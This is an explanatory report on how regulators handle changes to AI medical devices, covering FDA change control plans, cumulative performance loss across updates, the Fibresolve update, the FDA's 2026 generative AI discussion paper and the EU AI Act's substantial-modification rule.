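The FDA only asks makers to consider some things a hospital might want, including whether users can decline an update and whether the maker will run old patient data through the new model and tell users about any differences that matter for treatment. The right to decline or delay an update could be important to a hospital that chose its alert threshold to suit the old version, as Michigan did with the sepsis model.

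### How small losses add up

In the intensive-care example, the maker measures the permitted loss from the original device. Suppose the maker measured it from the latest version instead, with the same 2-point margin. One update could then lower sensitivity from 90% to 88%, and five such updates would lower it to 80%, though each stayed within the margin. The software would then miss 200 of every 1,000 emergencies, twice as many as at the start.

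Statisticians call this "bio-creep". The term comes from drug trials that test whether a new drug is not much worse than an existing one. If each new drug then becomes the standard for judging the next, treatments can get steadily worse without any drug failing its trial.

A strict statistical test slows the decline but does not prevent it. With the confidence interval used above, a version that is really 2 points worse than the last would pass only about one time in 40. But a version that is 1 point worse, tested on 3,800 emergencies, would pass about half the time. Ten such attempts would lower sensitivity to around 85%.

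An inadequate version can pass by chance even when the maker compares every version with the original. If 20 successive versions have a true sensitivity of exactly 88%, and each has a 2.5% chance of passing its own separate test, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. Reusing the same test data adds another problem, because the developers gradually learn what works on those particular patients.

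Feng, Emerson and Simon (2021), in *Approval policies for modifications to machine learning-based software as a medical device*, studied this by treating the approval of updates as a long series of hypothesis tests. In their simulations of several approval policies, bio-creep occurred regularly under policies that set no overall limit on errors.

The paper also proposes two policies that do limit approvals of bad updates. One controls their expected number, and the other controls their proportion of all approvals. Both build on existing statistical methods. In alpha-investing, the maker starts with an allowance for errors, uses some of it on each test and regains some when an update passes. Group-sequential testing lets the maker check results at intervals as data arrive, with stricter thresholds to allow for the repeated checks. Gate-keeping puts the comparisons in a fixed order, and a version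 must pass each one before going on to the next. In the simulations, the two policies controlled bad approvals and still let most of the useful updates through.

The guarantees assume that the patients and the source of data stay the same, which hospitals cannot count on. In December 2020 the FDA began a project with Feng, *Safe Algorithmic Change Protocols for Modifications to AI/ML-based Software*. The FDA's guidance relies on a simpler method, comparing each update with both the original device and the latest version. That should stop the slide from 90% to 80%, because an update at 86% would fail against the original even if it was close to the previous version. The FDA also asks how makers will avoid overfitting to test data they reuse. But it does not ask them to limit the chance of error across a whole series of updates, which Feng and colleagues proposed.

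A comparison with the original can still mislead if the patients have changed. Suppose the original model now detects only 80% of emergencies because the ward treats different illnesses. A new version that detects 79% is within 2 points of it but below the 90% that the FDA reviewed. The new version would fail a fixed minimum of 88%. A plan therefore needs to specify whether "the original" means the old model run on today's patients or the score it achieved before authorisation.

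The baseline can also move when a maker files a new submission. Section 515C partly guards against this by requiring a competitor that uses the device as its predicate to compare its product with the version the FDA authorised before any planned updates. But once the FDA has cleared an updated version in a later 510(k), that version can serve as a predicate. During that later review, the agency does not intend to review the earlier planned changes again, although it does want to know how the device currently performs. A loss of 2 points could become part of the new baseline unless a reviewer compared the figures with those in the original application.

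### Plans outside the United States

In October 2023 the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency published five guiding principles for change control plans in machine-learning devices. A plan should cover only specific changes within the device's intended use. The maker should base it on risk and evidence, be open with users about it, and manage it throughout the product's life.

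In August 2026, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators working to align their rules, completed *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026). The document extends the same five principles from machine learning to all medical device software. The plan it describes has the same three parts as the FDA's, with slightly different names, and also requires changes to stay within the original intended use. The document states that it is not meant to replace or modify any country's classification scheme.

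The IMDRF is less specific than the FDA about which changes are suitable, because its members have different laws. Some members may let a manufacturer make minor changes to a plan without new authorisation, while the FDA generally expects a submission. Some may not allow separate versions for individual hospitals or patients, and others may not accept plans at all. The EU's AI Act has its own exception for changes that a provider planned in advance. A manufacturer that sells in several countries might therefore be able to install an update in one country but have to wait for permission in another, leaving hospitals with different versions of the same product.

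The forum's document also describes drawbacks. A plan takes time to write and complicates the first review, and some regulators have to meet the same legal deadline whether or not an application contains one. The IMDRF suggests that a maker could avoid delaying a launch by leaving the plan out of its original application and adding it the first time it has to file for a change. By then the maker would also have some experience of the device in use, and might be better at predicting which changes it will need.

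## How change control plans have been used in practice

The maker of Fibresolve has published test results for an update it made to the program under a change control plan. Fibresolve analyses CT scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a scarring of the lungs with no known cause, and returns either "Suggestive of IPF" or "Inconclusive". More than 200 other lung diseases resemble IPF, and some need quite different treatment. If a CT scan leaves the diagnosis open, the next step may be a surgical biopsy, which can cause serious complications and occasionally death.

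### The first version and its plan

The Californian company Imvaria submitted Fibresolve to the FDA in June 2022, and the agency authorised it in 2024 as a new type of Class II device. The FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve* shows that the reviewers had doubts. The software had a sensitivity of 41% and a specificity of 87% on 300 stored cases, 83 of them IPF. Five specialists who reviewed the same patients' charts without biopsy results had a sensitivity of 13% and a specificity of 96%.

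The company aimed to show that the software's specificity was above 80% and that its sensitivity was no worse than the specialists'. The FDA disagreed with these endpoints because both favoured the software. The specialists had instructions to diagnose IPF only on strict criteria, so their sensitivity was easy to match. Their specificity would have been hard to match, but the company compared the software's with a fixed 80% instead. The scans also dated from 2005 to 2018, and the FDA was unsure how the software would perform on modern ones. The agency concluded that Fibresolve offered "a small probable benefit" and required a further study on modern scans once the product was on sale.

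*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) states that this original authorisation included the change control plan, but the agency's records contradict this. The 2024 decision summary mentions no plan, and the FDA (2025) authorised one on 7 November 2025, in a separate 510(k) that used the original Fibresolve as its predicate. The intended use and the class stayed the same. The input had been a CT scan, but the new wording said it "must include" a CT scan, which allowed other inputs to be added later.

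The plan permits three kinds of change: a new model architecture, new training data, and extra inputs besides the scan. These are broader than the hypothetical examples in the FDA's guidance. Each new version must perform no worse than the previous one, by the statistical standards the company used for the original device.

### What changed in version 2

Version 1 is a convolutional neural network, which analyses an image through small local filters. Version 2 keeps that network and adds a vision transformer, which relates each part of the scan to all the others. The transformer also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (FVC), the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath. The software combines the two models' outputs into one answer. If the extra information is missing, it uses version 1.

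The company trained the transformer on the more than 2,000 patients it had used to develop version 1. The extra measurements were available for 63% of the training cases. The company then tested version 2 on the same 300 patients as before, none of whom were in the training data.

Version 2 had to meet targets set in advance, with sensitivity above 30%, specificity above 80%, and neither more than 10 percentage points below version 1's. The company based the 10-point margin on the statistical uncertainty in version 1's results, where the measured sensitivity was 41% and the lower end of its confidence interval was 31%.

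The table gives the results, with patient numbers worked out from the published percentages.

| Patients | Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 300 | IPF cases detected | 34 of 83 (41.0%) | 37 of 83 (44.6%) |
| | Others correctly not flagged | 188 of 217 (86.6%) | 191 of 217 (88.0%) |
| 137 with thin-slice scans | IPF cases detected | 22 of 40 (55.0%) | 23 of 40 (57.5%) |
| | Others correctly not flagged | 80 of 97 (82.5%) | 82 of 97 (84.5%) |
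| 124 of those 137 whose diagnosis was unclear without a biopsy | IPF cases detected | 17 of 32 (53.1%) | 18 of 32 (56.2%) |
| | Others correctly not flagged | 79 of 92 (85.9%) | 80 of 92 (87.0%) |

The two versions gave different answers for only 10 of the 300 patients. The totals imply that version 2 was right for eight of them and version 1 for two. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in nine. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues call the improvement modest and not statistically significant.

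The evidence that version 2 is no worse is stronger. The confidence interval for the change in sensitivity ran from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 9.1, and the interval for specificity ran from a loss of 0.5 to a gain of 3.7. Version 2 would have passed even with a margin of 2 points.

A version that lost 10 points of sensitivity, the full margin, would miss about a quarter of the IPF cases that version 1 detects. The margin could matter more for later updates. The FDA's summary describes a comparison with the previous version, while the paper describes one with the version originally authorised. For a first update these are the same, but by the third or fourth, comparing only with the previous version could allow bio-creep, in which small losses accumulate across updates. The minimums of 30% for sensitivity and 80% for specificity would limit the total decline.

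### Weak points in the test

Doctors are supposed to use Fibresolve only on scans with slices no more than 3 mm thick, so the 137 patients with such scans matter most. Among them, version 2 found one more case of IPF than version 1 and raised two fewer false alarms. Its specificity was 84.5%, with a confidence interval from 76% to 90%, so the test does not establish that specificity is above 80% on these scans. The FDA had made much the same complaint about version 1.

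In patients whose lung capacity was still above 75% of normal, both versions detected only 11.8% of IPF cases, so the new inputs did not help detect mild or early disease, which is the hardest to see on a scan. Results were broadly consistent across hospitals and makes of scanner, though many of these groups were small. When the researchers left out three diagnoses that other studies often exclude, version 2's specificity on the full set was 88%, slightly below version 1's 89%.

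The paper concludes that age, sex and FVC add information that the scan does not supply. The test does not show this, because version 2 also has a new architecture. To separate the two effects, the company would have had to test a transformer that used only the scan. The FDA asks for separate assessments of this kind in its guidance, and the plan lists architecture and extra inputs as separate changes.

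The company also reused the old scans. This made the comparison fair, since both versions analysed the same patients, and it was far cheaper than a new clinical study. But it did not answer the FDA's original question about modern scanners, and it could not reveal drift. If Fibresolve had become less accurate in hospitals since 2018, both versions might still have scored just as well on the old scans.

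### What an outsider can check

Three of the paper's five authors worked at Imvaria, including its chief executive. The company did not have to file a new submission under the plan, so the paper is the main public evidence about the update.

The FDA's public database records that the device has an authorised plan. Anyone can also read the summary, which lists the three permitted changes and describes the tests in general terms. The 10-point margin and the 30% and 80% thresholds appear only in the paper. A reader can recalculate the results from the published tables but cannot rerun the test, because the registries control access to the scans they supplied and the company keeps the full design of the model secret. The researchers offer the model's outputs on request.

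The paper describes the targets for version 2 as the same ones the original device had to meet, but the FDA's account of the original study gives the sensitivity target as a comparison with the specialists and does not mention 30%. This discrepancy is hard to resolve from outside.

The FDA received the application on 30 June 2025 and cleared the plan 130 days later. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2025), a study of one year's authorisations, reports a median review time of 146 days for AI radiology devices in 2024. Imvaria might therefore have waited about as long if it had filed a 510(k) for version 2 instead. The plan should save review time from the second update onwards.

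### How many devices have plans

Few AI devices have a change control plan. In a research letter in *JAMA Health Forum*, Patryk Dabek of Washington University in St. Louis and colleagues found plans for 43 (5.4%) of 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, as reported in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). The first plan dates from the third quarter of 2023.

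Dabek and colleagues also checked what the public could learn about each plan:

| Element | Share of the 43 plans |
|---|---|
| List of modifications | 90% |
| Modification protocol | 83% |
| Plan for notifying users | 74% |
| Impact assessment | 72% |
| All four | 72% |

Among the plans that covered notification, 70% relied on changes to the labelling or instructions, 33% on messages in the software, 30% on writing to users directly and 18% on release notes. Just over half used two or more of these methods. A nurse or radiologist is more likely to notice an on-screen message than a revised manual, but only a third of these plans included one.

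Other researchers get different totals. The study of 2024 authorisations found plans in 28 of 168 summaries, or 16.7%. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, a review of records up to April 2026, found 34 radiology AI devices with plans, 22 of which the FDA cleared in 2025. The 28 from 2024 and the 22 from 2025 add up to 50, more than Dabek and colleagues found in three years. Inconsistencies in the FDA's own records may explain part of the difference. In the radiology review, the agency's database and its summary of the device disagreed in 9 of the 34 cases, and the reviewers had to settle each one by hand. In all of these counts, most AI devices have no plan.

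The radiology review scored the public description of each plan out of 8. The average was 5, and at least one scored 0. None of the public summaries described continuous performance monitoring or a level of drift that would trigger retraining. The confidential plans may contain both, but a hospital choosing between two products could not tell from the summaries which maker had committed to act if accuracy fell.

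### Why so few makers use them

Dabek and colleagues call the low use of change control plans a possible "missed opportunity" and attribute it to barriers that remain "unidentified". Several explanations exist, some better supported than others.

Some direct evidence supports timing as an explanation. About two-thirds of the radiology plans date from 2025, the year after the FDA completed its guidance, and many of the 794 devices went through review before that guidance was final. If timing explains the low share of devices with plans, that share should rise over the next few years.

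Another possibility is that the permitted changes are too narrow. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications*, an article on EU plans to adopt the same mechanism, points out that a maker can include only changes it foresees when it applies, and that makers of innovative AI often cannot foresee their changes. The restriction is real, but the idea that it deters makers is an inference. Fibresolve's plan, which allows a new architecture and new inputs, suggests that the FDA can be flexible when a maker asks.

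The work of preparing a plan could plausibly deter makers from seeking one, and the IMDRF lists it as a drawback, but none of the studies above measured this. Dabek and colleagues found that makers with different levels of experience had obtained plans, which is weak evidence against the idea that only companies with large regulatory departments can prepare them.

Indirect evidence suggests that the alternatives to a change control plan are quick and simple enough for companies to use instead. The 159 AI devices that took the 510(k) route in 2024 had a median review time of 151 days, and 20 of them used the simpler special 510(k). A company that updates its model every two years may reasonably prefer an occasional filing to committing to a plan in advance.

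The last explanation is that makers plan few updates, which fits the fact that most marketed devices are locked. However, the article on EU reform argues that makers sell static models because documenting changes is costly. If the same is true in the United States, makers plan few updates because of the burden that change control plans are supposed to relieve. The study of 2024 authorisations suggests instead that makers are unsure how to run a changing model under the FDA's expectations, though its only evidence for this is the low uptake itself.

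### Evidence, adverse events and recalls

To judge an update, an outsider needs to know how well the device worked before it, and that information is scarce for most AI devices. In 2024, only 49 of 168 summaries gave both sensitivity and specificity. Evidence about patients' health is rarer still. HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026) describes a study by Rawan Abulibdeh of the University of Toronto and colleagues, who could link only 2.5% of 1,357 authorised AI devices to registered prospective trials. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* reports that just three devices had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths or hospital readmissions.

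Recalls are better documented. Under US law, a recall can be a correction or a removal, so a software fix can count as one. In August 2025, MedTech Dive reported on a study of 950 AI devices that found 182 recalls involving 60 of them. Diagnostic or measurement errors were the most common cause, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices up to August 2024. Makers recalled 43 of them, at a median of 458 days after authorisation. The recall rate was 2.6% for devices with a clinical performance study and 7.8% for those without. But much of the risk seems to lie in hardware. Products that combined software with a physical device had a recall rate of 12.1%, compared with 2.1% for software alone. After the researchers adjusted for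 this and other factors, the link between missing clinical information and recalls was weak enough to be compatible with no effect.

The same team looked for safety reports in the FDA's adverse-event database and in notices from regulators in 18 European countries. They found none for 826 of the 903 devices. That is only mildly reassuring, since a gradual loss of accuracy is not a reportable event. Ren and colleagues did not study software updates as a factor.

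Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, come closest to linking recalls with changes. They sorted 162 recalls of AI devices by recorded root cause. Eleven (7%) had a cause related to a change, compared with 5% for all 510(k) devices. With so few cases, the difference could easily be due to chance. Only seven of the eleven concerned software changes, and the categories do not show whether any of those involved retraining a model.

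The true share could also be higher than 7%, because the makers were still investigating 37 of the recalls. Another 68 came under "software design", which could cover a fault in the original product or one introduced by a later version. To tell them apart, a researcher would need to know which version was running when the fault appeared and when the maker had released it.

### Updates that leave no public record

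None of these studies shows how many authorised changes makers have carried out. Dabek and colleagues counted plans, and a plan may go unused for years. A maker does not file a new application when it uses a plan, so the FDA's database entry for Fibresolve looks the same whether Imvaria has updated the software once, five times or never. Even the paper on version 2, which describes the update as implemented, gives neither a release date nor the number of hospitals that have it.

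The effect of such updates on patients is also unknown. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues measured agreement with a reference diagnosis but not whether anyone avoided a biopsy or started treatment sooner, although these patients waited a median of 213 days for a final diagnosis. Such effects would be difficult to detect even with good records, because the update changed the answer for only one patient in 30.

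## The FDA's 2026 proposal for generative AI medical devices

On 18 August 2026 the FDA asked the public how it should regulate medical devices that use generative AI, which produces text or images. The agency took comments on its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, until 19 October under docket FDA-2026-N-7874. The paper is not guidance, and it changes no policy and sets no expectations for the evidence in future applications. The FDA also left open whether it has the legal power to do what the paper describes.

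Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) says that many companies had expected draft guidance and warns that formal policy could be months or years away. The FDA took more than five years to turn its 2019 discussion paper on AI devices into final guidance on change control plans. But it authorised the first such plans in 2020, so companies may see the new ideas applied in individual decisions well before any guidance.

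### Open-ended questions and variable answers

Fibresolve gives one of two answers about a CT scan, so its maker could count how often each was right. A device that talks to patients can receive any question in any wording, and may answer the same question differently the next time. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists other difficulties the FDA sees. One device may perform several subtasks, and its maker can change how it behaves without retraining the model, by editing its instructions, its safety filters or the way it looks up information.

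A fixed intended use is also harder to maintain because the user steers the conversation. Suppose a maker describes its chatbot as a source of general information about heart disease. A user asks what causes chest pain, then mentions having some now, then asks whether to call an ambulance. If the chatbot replies that the pain sounds like heartburn, it has directed a decision about a possible emergency, even though neither the software nor its stated purpose has changed.

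A maker can avoid much of this by giving the language model a small role. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), an analysis by a consultancy that helps companies obtain FDA clearance, describes an UpDoc product that the FDA cleared through a 510(k) in December 2025. The product holds a conversation, but it runs on fixed rules and a clinician supervises it. MedTech Dive reported that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way, which is consistent with UpDoc's clearance only if the product was not yet on sale.

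### The two-axis grid

The FDA suggests placing each function of a device on a grid. One axis measures how independently the function acts. It starts with information that does not direct the user, such as a heart-risk score, and goes on to information that directs an action, then to action under a clinician's supervision, and finally to fully autonomous action. The other axis measures how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Four of the paper's examples, as Innolitics reports them, show how the axes combine:

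| | Less serious if wrong | More serious if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gives information or advice | Hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Whether to go to the emergency department with chest pain |
| Acts autonomously | Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starting orders for clot-dissolving drugs after a stroke |

Of the four, the poison ivy advice carries the least risk and the stroke orders carry the most. The axes alone do not determine whether the chest-pain adviser is riskier than the antibiotic prescriber, so a regulator would have to decide how to weigh independence against harm.

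Several factors can change a function's place on the grid. The law firm WSGR notes that the same output may carry more risk if it goes to a patient instead of a professional, or to a generalist instead of a specialist, because the recipient is less able to check it. The FDA would judge advice by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" would not make it less directive. For functions that tell people when to seek care, the agency would count both missed emergencies and needless hospital trips as harms.

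The FDA would also assess how conversations could realistically unfold, since a chat can begin by giving information and end by directing an action. This departs from basing a tier on intended purpose. The heart-disease chatbot would start in the least directive column and move into more directive ones during a single conversation, and its maker would have to test the later part too.

The grid does not replace Classes I to III. Covington finds no explanation of how it maps onto them, or of how much evidence the FDA would expect in each part of it. The grid also does not determine which functions are devices. The agency's January 2026 guidance on decision-support software still governs that, although it matters in both documents whether the user can check an output independently. For now, a company could know where its product belongs on the grid without knowing the product's class, its route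 to market or the size of the study it needs.

### Testing a device like a clinician

No examiner tests a doctor on every case the doctor might meet. Medical schools and licensing boards test a sample of knowledge and skills, then supervise the doctor with real patients. The FDA is considering a similar "competency-based" approach for devices that nobody can test exhaustively. It would begin with benchmarking, which means running the device through standard sets of test cases without involving patients. Innolitics lists ten elements, which fall into four groups:

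| Group | Examples of what testers would look for |
|---|---|
| Safety | Recognition of emergencies; resistance to manipulation; expressing uncertainty when the evidence is contested |
| Clinical proficiency | Knowledge of current guidelines; good follow-up questions; correct doses; clear explanations |
| Generalisability | Consistent answers across repeated runs, different wordings, accents and groups of patients |
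| Agentic skills, for devices that carry out tasks in several steps | Safe planning; noticing when a tool has failed; asking a human before an irreversible step |

A device could fail by refusing too many requests or by answering too freely. The maker would have to test the finished product, including its instructions, filters and screens, because a high score for the underlying general-purpose model (which the FDA calls a "foundation model") is weak evidence of how a product built on it will perform.

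After benchmarking comes clinical confirmation, for which the FDA describes five methods in rising order of rigour:

1. run the device on stored data from real patients;
2. run it in a working clinic but hide its outputs, as Mass General Brigham did with the second Epic sepsis model;
3. have trained actors play patients;
4. have clinicians judge its answers in real cases;
5. run a prospective study, sometimes a randomised trial.

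The riskier the device, the more rigorous the method would be, and not every device would need a prospective study.

Deciding what counts as a pass is hard when a question has no single right answer. The FDA suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a panel of clinicians, or with a median clinician. A device that only matched the median would be worse than half of the profession, but it might still help a patient who would otherwise see nobody. The agency therefore also asks whether a device should sometimes be compared with the care patients would get without it. In other cases, it may be right to test the clinician and the device together, as Gerke and colleagues argued in 2020.

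In *Regulating a Moving Target*, a post on the FDA Law Blog, Lenz (2026) doubts that the new vocabulary adds much, since benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially the verification and validation that device makers already do. Lenz's more serious complaint is that the FDA does not explain how to write design requirements for a product whose outputs vary. Pass marks are supposed to come from those requirements, so that question arguably needs to be settled before anyone chooses a test.

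The premarket results would also become a baseline. After a change, the maker would "re-benchmark" the device by testing the same capabilities to see whether it had got worse. The FDA is considering a range of controls for such changes, from a note in the maker's quality records to authorisation before release, with change control plans as one option in between.

Re-benchmarking is less reliable when the test questions are public. A newer model trained on vast quantities of text may have already seen them, so a device's score could rise after an update that made it no better with patients. The FDA recognises this problem and asks whether independent organisations could keep some test data secret.

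### Less certainty before sale, more monitoring afterwards

The FDA's most consequential question is whether it should accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks in return for stronger post-market monitoring. WSGR describes three kinds of monitoring. The maker could repeat the benchmarks on a schedule and after events such as a model change. Independent clinicians could review samples of real conversations, or the maker could watch for drift caused by changes in the patients, the data or the model's components.

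Innolitics argues most forcefully for the trade. It argues that a premarket study tests one version on one population, months before launch, and that the company pays for it before earning anything. It adds that monitoring can find failures nobody predicted, and that a serious manufacturer will do it anyway. The firm has an interest in the trade, since it sells this kind of work and its representative proposed the same trade to an FDA advisory committee in 2024. But its argument about unpredicted failures is sound, because no study of the Epic sepsis model before 2020 could have shown how COVID-19 would affect the model's alerts.

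Testing before release can also miss rare failures. Suppose a device gives a dangerous answer in one conversation in 1,000. A test of 500 conversations would have about a 61% chance of missing the problem (0.999⁵⁰⁰). To be 95% sure that the true rate was below one in 1,000, the maker would need about 3,000 test conversations without a dangerous answer. Once the device was handling 100,000 conversations a month, it would give about 100 dangerous answers a month, which monitoring could detect.

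After a device goes on sale, clinicians who read its conversations at random would still have to read about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one dangerous answer, as many as in testing before sale. Sampling after sale does draw on questions from real patients, and the maker has revenue to pay the reviewers, but by the time reviewers find a dangerous answer, a patient has already received it.

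Software could reduce how much clinicians have to read, and the FDA asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of the monitoring. If a screening program caught 90% of the dangerous answers and wrongly flagged 1% of the safe ones, clinicians would read 1,089 of the 100,000 conversations and find 90 of the 100 dangerous answers. But someone would first have to verify the 90% figure, and a program built on the same model as the device might miss the same dangers. The FDA also asks how it should evaluate these agents.

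Lenz thinks the premarket ideas fit within existing processes but the post-market ones may require new legal authority. The FDA's current quality rules might also need updating. Under those rules, a design change triggers new checks after release, so a device that drifts without a design change may not trigger any.

The FDA has also offered this trade before. Its guidance on weighing benefits and risks lets manufacturers use post-market data to answer remaining questions about effectiveness, but in Lenz's experience the device centre has been reluctant to allow it. The guidance covers PMA and De Novo applications, whereas most AI devices go through the 510(k) pathway.

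Fibresolve is a small example of the FDA accepting the trade. It is not encouraging, because the published test of version 2 did not resolve the agency's doubts about modern scans. A promise of later evidence is of little use unless the FDA sets a deadline and says what will happen if the evidence is late or bad. Withdrawing a product is also harder than refusing one, because hospitals and patients have come to depend on it.

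The trade is much easier to defend for functions like the poison ivy adviser, where a wrong answer does limited harm while the evidence comes in, than for functions involving clot-dissolving drugs, which can cause fatal bleeding. If the FDA adopts it, the authorisation should specify how many conversations reviewers will read, how often, and the failure rate at which the device would come off the market.

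### When the supplier changes the model

If a cleared device sends each patient's question to a general-purpose model on another company's servers, that company could replace the model overnight. The default rule for modifications was not designed for this case. Under that rule, a maker is supposed to assess a change before making it, but this change would reach patients before the maker knew about it. The FDA says the maker must evaluate the finished device, whoever supplies its parts. It asks for advice on how makers should detect suppliers' changes, and mentions contracts and technical controls as possibilities.

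One technical control is to run the same tests every night. Innolitics asked the FDA in October 2024 whether that would be enough to detect when a cloud supplier changes a model without notice. A large drop in performance would show up by the next morning, after some patients had used the new model. Subtler changes are harder to detect, partly because a model's answers vary even when it hasn't changed. Even with a false alarm rate of 1% per night, the maker would get three or four false alarms a year. The tests would also miss any new fault that their questions did not cover.

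A maker therefore needs to do more than track the device's output. At the advisory committee's 2024 meeting, according to an FDA summary, an invited speaker named Dreyer suggested also validating any change in the underlying model separately. The maker can do that before the new model is used with patients only if it knows that a change is coming.

Innolitics advises makers to negotiate two things with their suppliers: advance notice of changes, and version pinning. Pinning means that the supplier keeps running a specified version for the customer until the customer chooses to move. The supplier's change then becomes an ordinary update. The maker can:

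1. test the successor in the finished device while patients still use the old version;
2. compare the results with the premarket baseline;
3. switch if the successor passes, under a change control plan if it has one that covers new models, or after a new submission if the change requires one.

This works only while the supplier keeps the old version running. If the successor fails and the supplier then retires the old version, the maker has to switch to a different model, which is a major change, or stop selling the device. A notice period shorter than the time needed for testing or an FDA review would cause the same problem. A 510(k) review typically takes about five months, so a month's notice would not be enough for a change that needed one. A small device company may also struggle to get special terms from a supplier with millions of other customers.

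Pinning has a medical cost too. A pinned model is a locked model, and its knowledge of treatment guidelines gets older every month.

The FDA's other idea is a voluntary "Foundation Model Device Master File". Master files already let a supplier give the FDA confidential information that device makers can cite, with permission, in their own applications. Innolitics reports that the file for a general-purpose model could describe its architecture, training data sources, known failures in healthcare, results for different patient groups, safety filters and the supplier's commitments to announce updates. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that a file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and each maker would still have to show that its device was safe and effective.

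Such files would make reviews more efficient, because the FDA could examine a model's information once instead of piecing it together from every application. They would do less for the maker whose model changed overnight. A maker can cite a confidential file without seeing its contents, so it would still need its own contract to learn about updates. The FDA, though, would know which devices cited the same model. If an update caused trouble in one device, the FDA could warn the makers of the others, which would help with the linked failures that Kolt and colleagues worry about.

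Suppliers don't have to take part, and the FDA concedes that they have "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make the files useful. Innolitics thinks suppliers might take part to win medical customers. For a large AI developer, though, healthcare may be too small a part of the business to justify opening its training data to a regulator.

### What the commenters want

The FDA received more than 500 comments, and the advice varied widely, according to *GenAI*, a news report by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. Commenters disagree most sharply about who should be responsible for a device once clinicians are using it. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing healthcare providers want technology companies to be responsible for safety and performance because, they argue, the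 makers are best placed to evaluate their own tools.

Their argument is strongest for changes to the model, which a hospital cannot inspect. It is weaker for changes in a hospital's patients or working practices, which the maker may be unable to see. Michigan's nurses knew about the surge of sepsis alerts because they were on the ward. A workable division of duties would probably require makers to test and hospitals to supply data and report problems, but small hospitals would need help even with that.

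AdvaMed, which represents device manufacturers, opposed universal monitoring requirements in its response to an earlier FDA request about AI devices in general. It argued that existing quality rules already provide "robust mechanisms", MedTech Dive reported. In its *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices*, also from an earlier consultation, the American Hospital Association identified gaps in evaluation after deployment and asked the FDA to adapt its adverse-event reporting to AI. A regulator that accepts less evidence before sale will depend more on such reports.

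In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device makers, model suppliers and health systems, endorses the grid's two axes as a way to plan tests and manage risk. But it does not want the grid to become, in effect, a new classification system or to determine a device's route to market automatically. It also objects to treating a tool as riskier merely because patients use it, arguing that a tool that gathers information for a later appointment is very different from one that recommends an immediate change of medication.

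The Chamber asks for objective criteria, with worked examples, so that two reviewers would place the same device in the same position. It also warns against abrupt boundaries, because companies would design products to stay just inside them, much as Paz predicts. These requests are hard to satisfy together, because criteria precise enough for every reviewer to reach the same answer tend to create such boundaries. The FDA would have to choose how much predictability to give up for a smoother scale.

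On testing, the Chamber dislikes the word "competency" because it thinks the word implies a general, human-like ability. It would prefer the FDA to assess the specific tasks a device is meant to perform. The difference is partly about wording, since the FDA also intends to choose benchmarks to suit each device's intended use. The difference matters more for a chatbot that users can lead outside its intended use, because a test limited to the intended tasks would not show how the chatbot behaves there.

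The FDA's question about using outside organisations may also prove contentious. In an earlier round of comments on generative AI, AdvaMed argued that third-party quality laboratories could duplicate the agency's work and might lack the context to judge products properly, according to RAPS's *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach*. But the secret test sets that would make re-benchmarking credible must be kept by someone independent of both the maker and the model supplier, so the FDA would have to keep them itself if outside laboratories did not.

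The American Medical Association's *AMA outlines path forward for FDA oversight of genAI in medicine* calls for risk-based oversight that protects patients and supports responsible innovation, a position most other commenters could accept.

The FDA has not yet chosen between these positions. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reports that FDA officials discussed frameworks for generative AI with their British counterparts at an industry conference in Boston in October. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the agency was still planning to develop its policy in early November. Until the FDA has a policy, makers of generative devices have to apply through the same routes as other device makers and propose their own tests.

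## High-risk systems and substantial modification under the EU AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system that undergoes a "substantial modification" counts as a new system and needs a new conformity assessment. The rule covers medical devices as well as software that ranks job applicants. No company has had to apply it yet, because the duties for high-risk systems do not start until December 2027.

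### Two routes to high-risk status

Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of the older product-safety laws listed in the Act's Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and if that law requires an outside check before sale. Government-authorised testing organisations called notified bodies carry out these checks. A medical app's tier under the AI Act therefore depends on its class under EU device law. An app that the maker may certify alone is not high-risk under Article 6(1), but it becomes high-risk if device law moves it into a class that needs a notified body.

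The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, clarified what counts as a safety component. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or quality control does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger people. For example, a lift might use a camera to count waiting passengers and send enough cars. If the maker later uses the same camera to stop the doors closing on someone, the software becomes a safety component, even if the image recognition has not changed.

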